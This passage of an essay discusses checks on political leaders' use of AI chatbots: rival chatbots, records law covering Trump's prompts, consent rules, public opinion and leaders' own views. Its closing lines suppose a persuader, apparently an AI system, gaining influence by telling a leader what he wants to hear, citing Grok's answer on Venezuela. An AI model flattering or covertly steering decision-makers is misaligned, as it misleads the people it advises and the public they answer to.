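Rivals with their own chatbots may be a better check. Na Kyung-won, a South Korean legislator, responded to Lee's post by reporting a warning from Gemini that his justification for inviting the agency heads could threaten their political neutrality. She also accused him of wording his question to get a favourable answer. If Lee had kept the exchange private, his critics could not have known which argument to test.

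Laws on official records are meant to prevent that kind of secrecy. Raskin and Garcia argue that the Presidential Records Act, which makes a president's official papers public property, covers Trump's prompts and the chatbots' answers. The Justice Department concluded in April 2026 that the act is unconstitutional, a view that members of Congress dispute in *House Democrats Litigation Task Force submits amicus brief defending Watergate era law*. DRG News (2026) reports that in May a federal court ordered the White House Office and the president's advisers to comply with the act. The National Archives advises federal agencies to keep AI results they rely on in decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

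Records can reveal influence only after the event, but a rule that requires someone else's consent can stop a bad decision in advance if the leader obeys it. The Democrats' letter says that Trump ordered the attack on Venezuela without authorisation from Congress. These checks therefore protect slow decisions, such as a new law, better than orders that a president can give within hours.

Public opinion gives leaders a reason to be careful with AI. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* describes surveys in Britain and Japan, where people were open to legislators using AI as a tool but strongly opposed to letting it make decisions. Kristersson faced a backlash in Sweden, where critics said voters had elected him, not ChatGPT. Such criticism could make leaders hide their use of AI instead of reducing it. When reporters asked Trump how he used AI, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that."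 The British government has rejected as "vexatious" later requests for longer lists of ministers' prompts.

Finally, leaders have interests and opinions of their own. A chief executive has strong reasons to resist advice that would lose her the company, however well a chatbot argues for it. Trump also seems hard to sway when he doesn't like the message. According to TIME's sources, as summarised in 24tv.ua's *Трамп радився з нейромережею Grok перед арештом Мадуро та назвав її геніальною*, he ignored polls showing public concern about AI because he is used to acting on his own judgement. A persuader would have a better chance with advice that such a leader wants to hear, such as Grok's answer about Venezuela.
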